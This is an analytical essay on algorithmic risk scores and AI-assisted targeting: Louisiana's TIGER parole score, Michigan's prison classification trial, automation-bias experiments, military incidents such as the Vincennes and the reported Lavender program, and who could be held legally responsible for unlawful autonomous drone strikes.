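The state's corrections department developed TIGER with researchers at Louisiana State University, using a $1.75 million federal grant. The project grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. ProPublica investigated the score with the local outlet Verite News. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk plenty of counselling, therapy and job training. In 2018 officials also began using the scores in parole decisions, but the parole board could still release someone with a poor score.

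A 2024 law removed that discretion. Only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk can now ask the board for parole. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a score to rule out so many of its prisoners automatically.

TIGER's inputs include the crimes a prisoner committed, his work history, his age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and whether the state has revoked his parole before. Hardly any of this can change in prison, and some of it partly reflects how heavily police patrolled his neighbourhood. The inputs leave out everything he has done in custody to reform himself.

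Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, officials told him that a moderate rating made him ineligible for parole. Earlier parole violations count heavily in the score, and decades ago he had broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

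Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but he went before the board in 2021. His warden praised how hard he had worked. One member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said he thought it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober and driving a truck, and he had not violated his parole. His case shows the kind of evidence the board can no longer hear from people with his rating. It doesn't show that the score is inaccurate, since most people in a moderate-risk group may do well.

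The threshold rule helps explain what went wrong. When TIGER was used only to choose people for extra help, a false positive meant that someone took a course he did not need. If that is a ninth as bad as failing to help someone who needed it, prisons should offer the course to anyone with more than a 10% chance of reoffending. Once the same rating blocks a hearing, a false positive can keep a person in prison for years. *C* is now far larger, so the threshold should be far higher, but the legislature attached the new penalty to the existing ratings.

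ProPublica's experts explain that a tool like this may predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend, but not which 40. Suppose the law keeps all 100 in prison. Under the threshold rule, this makes sense only if needlessly holding one person is less than two-thirds as bad as releasing one who reoffends. Some voters might accept that ratio, but the legislators did not have to state it. The 40% is an illustration, not TIGER's measured rate for its moderate group.

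Governor Jeff Landry, who supported the law, regarded early release as an insult to victims and blamed lenient sentences for violent crime. State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. The board's own reports do not fit his explanation well, because the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. A stronger argument for the law is that a fixed rule treats prisoners with the same rating equally, whereas a sympathetic warden may sway a board. But the law does this by excluding evidence that could distinguish between those prisoners.

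About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores.

ProPublica later found that the board had paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. The score cannot account for all of that decline. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in release fell from 48% to 26%. At the earlier release rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so roughly three-quarters of the decline came from holding fewer hearings.

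The score prevented some of those hearings, but the 2024 law also requires three years of clean conduct instead of one. The board's director says 2017 reforms had already led to the release of many prisoners with simpler cases. Approvals became rarer partly because the law now requires a unanimous vote, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members.

TIGER estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but it also leaves out whether keeping him in prison longer would make that less likely. Alexander had about five years left to serve when ProPublica first wrote about him, and the state will have to release him at the end of his sentence whatever his rating. Within five years of release, 40.3% of the people who had served their full sentences reoffended, compared with 22.2% of those released on parole. Boards choose safer people for parole, which probably explains much of the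 gap. But if parole supervision explains some of it, a rule that keeps riskier prisoners off parole could lead to more crime after their release.

### Michigan's 30 per cent

Michigan is testing a system that predicts violence inside prison. The trial began on 1 December 2026 in selected men's prisons. WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* reprints the corrections department's announcement. The state holds about 32,000 people at four main security levels, which determine how freely they can move and how closely staff watch them. People at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped develop the new system after assaults rose sharply in prisons across the country.

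The department expects its predictions of future violence to become about 30% more accurate. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement does not explain how the department arrived at this figure. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead describes 30% as the goal for reducing the risk of violence itself. Better forecasts would not necessarily reduce that risk, because staff would still have to use them to prevent assaults.

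Even if the 30% refers to accuracy, it could mean several things. Suppose the present system classifies 60 of every 100 prisoners correctly. A 30% increase in correct answers would bring that to 78, while 30% fewer mistakes would bring it to 72. The figure might also refer only to prisoners the system marks as dangerous. If 10 of every 100 marked prisoners now go on to attack someone, a 30% improvement would raise that to 13, and the other 87 would still face restrictions because of violence they were not going to commit.

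The trial may be hard to interpret. If the department moves a man to a stricter level because the system predicts that he will be violent, and he then attacks nobody, the prediction may have been wrong or the extra security may have worked. To find out which, the department could record predictions for some prisoners without acting on them and compare those predictions with what the prisoners later do. That could put staff and other inmates at some risk.

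In one respect the plan looks better than Louisiana's. The department says it will review classifications continually with current data, and it intends to test the tool before using it more widely. Out-of-date information can do harm. In a Capital News Service report published by the Daily Press, Hakim Crampton of the campaign group Citizens for Prison Reform described a young man who missed parole because officials had listed him as a gang member. When they looked again, they found that he had not been involved for years and took him off the list. He was then able to join a programme and later go home.

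Current data will prevent such mistakes only if the designers count leaving a gang as a reason to lower a prisoner's risk. The announcement does not specify what information the system uses, how the department will check for bias, or whether staff who know the prisoner can overrule the result.

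## Does a human reviewer restore judgement?

Many rules allow a machine to propose a target, a suspect or a risk level if a person approves the proposal before anyone acts on it. The reviewer is supposed to supply the judgement that the software lacks, for example by noticing that a man with a rifle is a hunter. But a person can approve a list of names without learning anything about the people on it.

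Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets refused | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Catches four in five wrong targets, refuses one in twenty right ones | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

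The reviewer who refuses at random approves targets that are as likely to be wrong as if nobody had reviewed them, even though she turns down 100 and may look independent. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to check whether review works. A better test is to slip in some proposals that the testers know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

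### What a reviewer needs

To catch most of the wrong targets, a reviewer needs time, independent information, authority to refuse and no penalty for refusing.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on the evidence and the workload. An analyst who has to review 200 names in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each, even if no case is urgent.

Independent information means evidence other than the machine's own output. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score can decide whether to trust the program, but can't check whether it is right about this person. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how American police arrested Angela Lipps after a face match. She spent about five months in jail, although she could prove that she had been in another state at the time of the crime.

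Authority to refuse means that a refusal stops the act. Louisiana's parole board lost this authority when the legislature made the TIGER score binding.

Penalties for refusing a machine's recommendation are often informal. An official who wrongly overrules a warning has to explain herself, while one who follows a wrong warning can blame the software. Output targets also discourage refusals, because each refusal puts the reviewer further behind.

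Rules on human judgement seldom state these conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, but Barco Cifuentes (2026) points out in *The Accountability Gap* that the directive does not define how deep or independent that judgement must be, or how much time and information it needs. A commander could comply on paper with a purely symbolic review.

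Even a reviewer who has all of these things may trust the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good advice from a machine.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

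After most answers, the participant received a recommendation and could change the answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of using AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little become overconfident in it, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

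But someone who changes an answer may be right to do so. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to follow a program that has passed extensive tests. The results on accuracy are more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

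The participants were ordinary adults, and soldiers might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

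These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it. When the researchers looked only at wrong AI advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians changed theirs about as often in both cases.

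Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias, but this is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524). This suggests that they counted all of those rounds. If they did, many of the "rejections" were rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to change. The researchers also accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

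### From a survey to an operations room

Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey has no deadly consequences, and participants do not have to stay alert through a night shift. Real danger might make people more careful, but stress and fatigue might make them less so.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, even when the survey described the adviser as well tested. Real systems are usually right, which can make their mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct matches in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The surveys may therefore underestimate automation bias in daily work. They also did not test whether people fail to act because a machine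 has given no alert.

The difference between cadets and civilians is probably real, but training may not be the cause. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of those invited to the study took part. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and experience with AI spread quickly in between. A better test would assign some officers to the training at random and compare them with the rest.

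### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Military crews have killed people both by misreading correct data and by trusting wrong data.

On 3 July 1988 the American warship Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain the plane was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian fighter jets. A sailor checked a timetable of commercial flights but missed this one, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain fired, and all 290 people on board died.

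Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew replaced a correct output with their own wrong judgement. But the crew may have misread the output more than they distrusted it. The display gave the plane's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare successive numbers during a battle. Aegis might still have shot down the airliner without human control, because correct data prevent a shot only if the system has a rule that uses them.

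Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communication links to check with headquarters. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track led to the destruction of an American F/A-18 and the death of its pilot.

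The systems that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that relied on automatic settings by default. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That training made some sense for a heavy missile attack, when operators would have no time to think. But Patriot units faced only nine enemy missiles in areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft, even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous.

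Telling every crew to trust its machine more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and telling them to trust it less would have had the reverse effect. The crews needed a second source of information they could use in time, such as a display that showed the airliner climbing or a working link to someone who could see more of the airspace.

### Lavender

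The most detailed allegations about human review of a targeting program come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used AI to generate targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reports that a program of that name marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior, during the first weeks of the war.

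The program reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain the method in the interview *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"*, drawing on press reports. The program starts with a small number of confirmed militants and searches phone records, locations, payments, family ties and other data for people who resemble them. The army then sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

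Before the war, officers could mark a person as a target only after cross-checking the evidence against him. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army reportedly decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of *‘Lavender’*, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the program's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the program for general use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 had no link to Hamas.

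The true number could be higher. A senior officer called B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, among whom misidentifications were probably more common. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, so some people could have counted as correct matches even though they were not fighters. The program also reportedly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's former phone.

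B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a militant's brother. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, but even 60 would take only 20 minutes, so a lack of time may not have been the main problem. The sources said that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence, that they had to treat the program's choice essentially as an order, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. If this is accurate, the review met none of the conditions for a meaningful check.

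Two sources said the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, although it had previously allowed no civilian deaths for that rank. It sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. The army reportedly preferred to bomb the men at home because they were easier to find there. It reportedly used another program, Where's Daddy?, to signal when they arrived, but sometimes the man was not in the house when the bomb fell.

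B.'s account bears on Arkin's case for unemotional machines. B. trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the unit, B. included, had lost people on 7 October. B. said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The program may have kept grief out of the choice of names, but by this account it also made killing easier for the people who approved the names.

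The Israeli army (IDF) denies most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes three human decisions. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide whether to strike. The army says it weighs expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

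On paper, the army's procedure is much better than the one B. described. Both accounts could be partly true if officers stopped following the procedure in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The army's claim that it does not use AI to predict who is a militant is hard to believe. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's data science and AI centre described a tool that learns from known militants, ranks other people by their similarity to them, and applies a threshold. He said the army had first used it in 2021, but also that people made the final decisions.

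Parts of the press account are also open to doubt. The sources are anonymous, and no outsider has inspected the program or its records. Citing a later Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the program's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the reviewers were less careless than Abraham's sources suggest, and the commanders bear more of the responsibility. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, what they opened and how often they refused would help settle the matter.

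In an opinion article, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) says the pressure for targets came from Israel's leaders. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war, where Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The army chief replied that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. After 35 days the army said it had attacked 15,000, an average of more than 400 a day. Ben Daniel argues that a signature given in seconds reveals very little about who is being killed or why.

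More careful review would not have helped if the reviewers' superiors wanted the result. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers for a documentary film. One officer said he had cleared strikes in hundreds of cases when he knew a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying. He explained that "the objective is to destroy". He had independent information about the people in the house and approved the bombing anyway, so this was not automation bias.

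### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that human operators can play a similar role in automated systems. When the system fails, the public and the authorities blame the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

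One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal mistakes while flying by hand. Much of the blame fell on them. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

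The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how unevenly blame can fall. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but had not correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to stop them losing concentration. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Vasquez had done something wrong, but Elish's argument does not require her to be innocent. Uber had also given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching for hours a machine that rarely required her to act.

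A military or police reviewer can end up in the same position. If B.'s account is true, an inquiry into one wrongful strike would find his approval more easily than any other human decision. The people who trained the program, accepted a 10% error rate, lowered the threshold and permitted 20 civilian deaths would be further removed from the strike, although they had much more influence over who died. Adding a reviewer can therefore give the organisation someone to blame, which makes the system look accountable without making it safer.

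The danger varies between organisations. The US Navy disciplined nobody aboard the Vincennes, even though the crew had misread correct data. An army that wants to protect its people can excuse the reviewer as well as the commander.

The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. A reviewer who had 20 seconds, no evidence and an order to approve deserves less blame than the people who arranged the review that way. He may still deserve some, because he could have objected. But an officer who had the authority to stop the strike and knew that a family was at home controlled the decision, so the idea should not excuse him.

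## Who could be punished for an unlawful machine killing in war?

An army inquiry can blame a reviewer on thin evidence, but a criminal court needs proof that a particular person committed a crime, usually on purpose. The July 2026 strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station is a useful test case because, if the Ukrainian account is right, nobody was reviewing the drone's choices when it killed three people.

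The International Criminal Court could try such a case. Russia has never joined, but Ukraine became a member in January 2025, and the court can prosecute war crimes committed on a member's territory whatever the suspect's nationality. Ukrainian courts could also try it, and they have convicted many Russian soldiers in their absence.

International courts generally try only human beings, not machines such as drones. Human Rights Watch quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's reason: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities."

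### What prosecutors would have to prove

Murder would probably be harder to prove than attacking a civilian object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, and writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". According to Kramer's sources, however, they sent the drone to one particular petrol station. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the attackers wanted anyone to die. If the operators knew that the station was civilian, they could be guilty even though the drone hit a wall instead of the tanks.

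The table compares what this charge requires with what investigators have reported.

| Prosecutors must prove that | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Russian forces launched the drone | Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage | An independent examination |
| Someone aimed it at the station | Terrain images and code on its minicomputer | Who loaded them, and on whose orders |
| The station was a civilian object | Local officials describe the targets as civilian | Whether soldiers were refuelling there |
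| The accused knew this | No published evidence | Orders, maps or messages about the target |

A defence lawyer would concentrate on the last two rows. A petrol station that fuels military vehicles can be a lawful target if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If the operators honestly believed that this one did, the ICC could not convict them of intending to attack a civilian object, even if the belief was careless.

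Evidence of other strikes would help the prosecution. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and had launched them in waves, Meduza reports. Within days of the July strike, another Russian drone set fire to a petrol station in the city, killing one person and wounding three, according to UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026). Repeated attacks on petrol stations look less like a mistake than a single attack does, whether or not the second drone had a pilot.

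Prosecutors usually have better evidence of intent when a pilot steers the drone. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* describes a video from Kherson, published in August 2026, in which a drone chases a market vendor. The man, who survived, said he had held up his vegetables to show the operator that he was a civilian. The operator had a live picture, but the drone kept chasing him. An inquiry for the UN Human Rights Council (2025) found that Russian forces had carried out many such attacks around Kherson over more than ten months, and concluded that they had intentionally attacked civilians and committed murder as a crime against humanity. If no operator was watching in the last seconds at the petrol station, prosecutors could not use a recording like this to show what an operator saw.

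### The operator

To convict an operator of killing the three people, the ICC would have to apply Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which sets the general requirement of intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). Someone who sends a drone to blow up propane tanks at a crowded station in the afternoon may well know that people will die, but if he attacks a closed station at three in the morning, he may know only that someone could die.

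Article 30 probably does not cover *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking a serious risk that somebody might die. In the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2009, ICC judges held that an accused who did not want a result must have known it was virtually certain. Appeal judges used the same standard in another case in 2014. Lawyers have disputed the point. Mohamed Badar reports the view of Kai Ambos, a German professor of criminal law, that Article 30 might include some forms of *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it.

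Other courts have required a lower degree of fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for unlawful killing, though gross negligence was not, according to the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service.

Whether the operators knew that the drone would hit civilians, or only that it might, matters most when they aimed at a lawful target. Suppose they had sent the drone to a military fuel depot and it had turned towards a petrol station with similar tanks. If they knew that this model made such a mistake on one mission in 50, they took a real risk, but they could not have known that the drone would hit civilians on that mission.

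The result looks different over a whole campaign. If *q* is the chance of a wrongful strike on each mission and the missions are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in *n* missions is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 2%, the chance that the drones wrongly attack somebody at least once in 200 missions is about 98%. An officer who approved all 200 could be almost sure that this would happen. But prosecutors normally charge a particular attack, and it is unclear whether a court would convict someone for a death that was nearly certain over the campaign but unlikely in any one mission. Machines make this question more pressing because an army can measure their error rate in advance.

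An operator might also plead that he was following orders. Under the Rome Statute this defence works only if he had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to attack a petrol station that plainly served only civilians would probably be manifestly unlawful.

### The commander

A commander who ordered the strike on the petrol station, knowing it was civilian, would be guilty of ordering a war crime, whether a drone or an artillery crew carried it out.

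Under *command responsibility*, commanders who did not order a crime can still be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable if forces under his effective control commit crimes because he failed to control them properly. This applies only if he knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or were about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crimes or refer them for investigation.

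Human Rights Watch argues that this rule doesn't work for machines. A robot cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent, and he cannot punish a robot either.

In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Mako takes the opposite view, that a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects can be liable for war crimes under this doctrine. That rule would be sensible, but it is hard to read Article 28 that way because it requires crimes by "forces". To apply the article to a drone that went wrong on its own, a court would have to treat the drone as a soldier and attribute a criminal state of mind to it.

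However, the people who programmed the drone are also subordinates. If they knowingly aimed it at a civilian petrol station, they committed a crime, and any commander who should have known and did nothing could be liable under Article 28. So using a machine rules out command responsibility only where nobody below the commander committed a crime. That was probably not the case in the Zaporizhzhia strike, though it would be in the imaginary example of a drone that mistook a petrol station for a depot.

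Human Rights Watch also asks whether a wrongful strike by one robot would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. I think it should if they run the same software, because two copies of a program will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's murder of a prisoner is weak evidence about what another soldier will do. After the first mistaken strike on a petrol station, a commander who sent up more of the drones without investigating would find it hard to plead ignorance. Under present law, that would help prosecutors only if they could also prove an underlying crime.

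In 2024 the ICC accused four senior Russians of attacks on civilian objects over strikes on Ukraine's power system. It issued arrest warrants for two commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, and later for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. Russia has not surrendered any of them, and the ICC does not hold trials without the accused. For Zaporizhzhia too, arresting a suspect may be harder than proving what he knew.

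### Programmers and suppliers

If the Ukrainian account is right, somebody taught the drone's software to recognise propane tanks. That person might answer that he expected the drones to fly to army depots, where such tanks are kept. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime, but only if their purpose is to facilitate it. A programmer who merely knew that the army might misuse his software would lack that purpose. A separate rule covers anyone who contributes to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. It would cover a programmer who kept improving the software after learning that the army was using it against petrol stations.

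Identifying the maker could take some work. CSIS traces the Molniya, the type of drone involved, to civilian engineers and volunteer groups who experimented in garages before the state selectively stepped in. The person who wrote the recognition code may never have met the crew that launched the drone.

The American company Nvidia, which made the minicomputer, is even further from criminal liability. The Insider reports that Nvidia said it does not sell the device in Russia and cannot track what resellers do with it. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions. These discoveries give Nvidia reason to watch its distributors more closely, but they fall far short of proving that it meant to help anyone attack a petrol station.

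Courts have convicted suppliers who knew how their products would be used. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to Nazi camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for mustard gas. Lawyers writing for Just Security have examined whether Iranian officials could be liable over the Shahed drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. A government that supplies attack drones to an army at war knows who will use them and for what purpose, while a chipmaker whose product passes through several resellers may not.

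A victim's family could instead sue for compensation without having to prove criminal intent. In December 2025, Ukrainians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons.

A company that builds weapons for the American military has stronger legal defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash blamed the design of an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A maker of targeting software could use this defence if it had disclosed the software's error rates. The army would have bought the weapon knowing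 those rates, but a victim's family might not be able to sue the army either.

Relatives of people killed when the Vincennes shot down an airliner faced both barriers. They sued the United States and companies that had helped make the Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

Even without these immunities, a family would have to prove the software was defective. Human Rights Watch points out that a wrongful death would not prove this, since the program may have worked as designed. The family would need expert witnesses, and perhaps a comparable weapon to show that a safer design was possible.

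Contractors sometimes lose lawsuits. In 2024 an American jury ordered the company CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. But that case concerned the conduct of people working there, and jurors can understand an interrogation more easily than an image classifier.

### The state

In principle, Russia itself is easier to hold responsible than anyone who worked on the drone. Jurist's *Romania dispatch* (2026), which discusses Russian drones that strayed over the border, explains that a state answers for wrongful acts attributable to it "regardless of intent". Under Additional Protocol I, a warring state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

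The Lieber Institute essay suggests that it is hard to attribute a strike to a state when a machine acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. I doubt this is much of an obstacle when soldiers launched the machine, because the state chose to release it, just as it would choose to fire an inaccurate rocket.

State responsibility still requires a breach of the law. An attack on a civilian petrol station would be a breach, but an army that took every feasible precaution before its drone killed the farmer on the tractor may have broken no rule. His family would then have no claim to reparation, even if everyone agreed that the drone was the army's.

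Enforcement is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights cannot consider the Zaporizhzhia strike, because Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. National courts generally have to respect other states' immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 even for claims over Nazi war crimes in Italy and Greece. Even where a case can go ahead, the army may keep the weapon's design and training data secret.

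Ukrainians can file claims with an international Register of Damage in The Hague, and in December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide the claims. This may be the most realistic way for the three families to get money. They would not have to identify the person who programmed the drone, but Russia might not pay even if the commission decided in their favour.

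### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan suggest that human attackers don't usually face punishment for killing civilians by mistake, so these obstacles may not be a consequence of automation.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, killing 42 people. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had captured. When their targeting system pointed them to an empty field, they picked out a large building nearby that seemed to match a description from the ground. MSF staff telephoned the military during the attack, but the firing continued.

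The American investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military took administrative or disciplinary measures against 16 people, including a general. The measures included reprimands, suspension and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said that the term "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts, and that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The United States offered $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF wanted an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

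On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone crew killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family. Seven of the ten dead were children. The military had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours and apparently mistook containers of water for explosives. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous".

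The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, which led people to read each new fact as support for what they already believed. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. The inspector general concluded that nobody had broken the law, and in December the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. It offered the family condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan.

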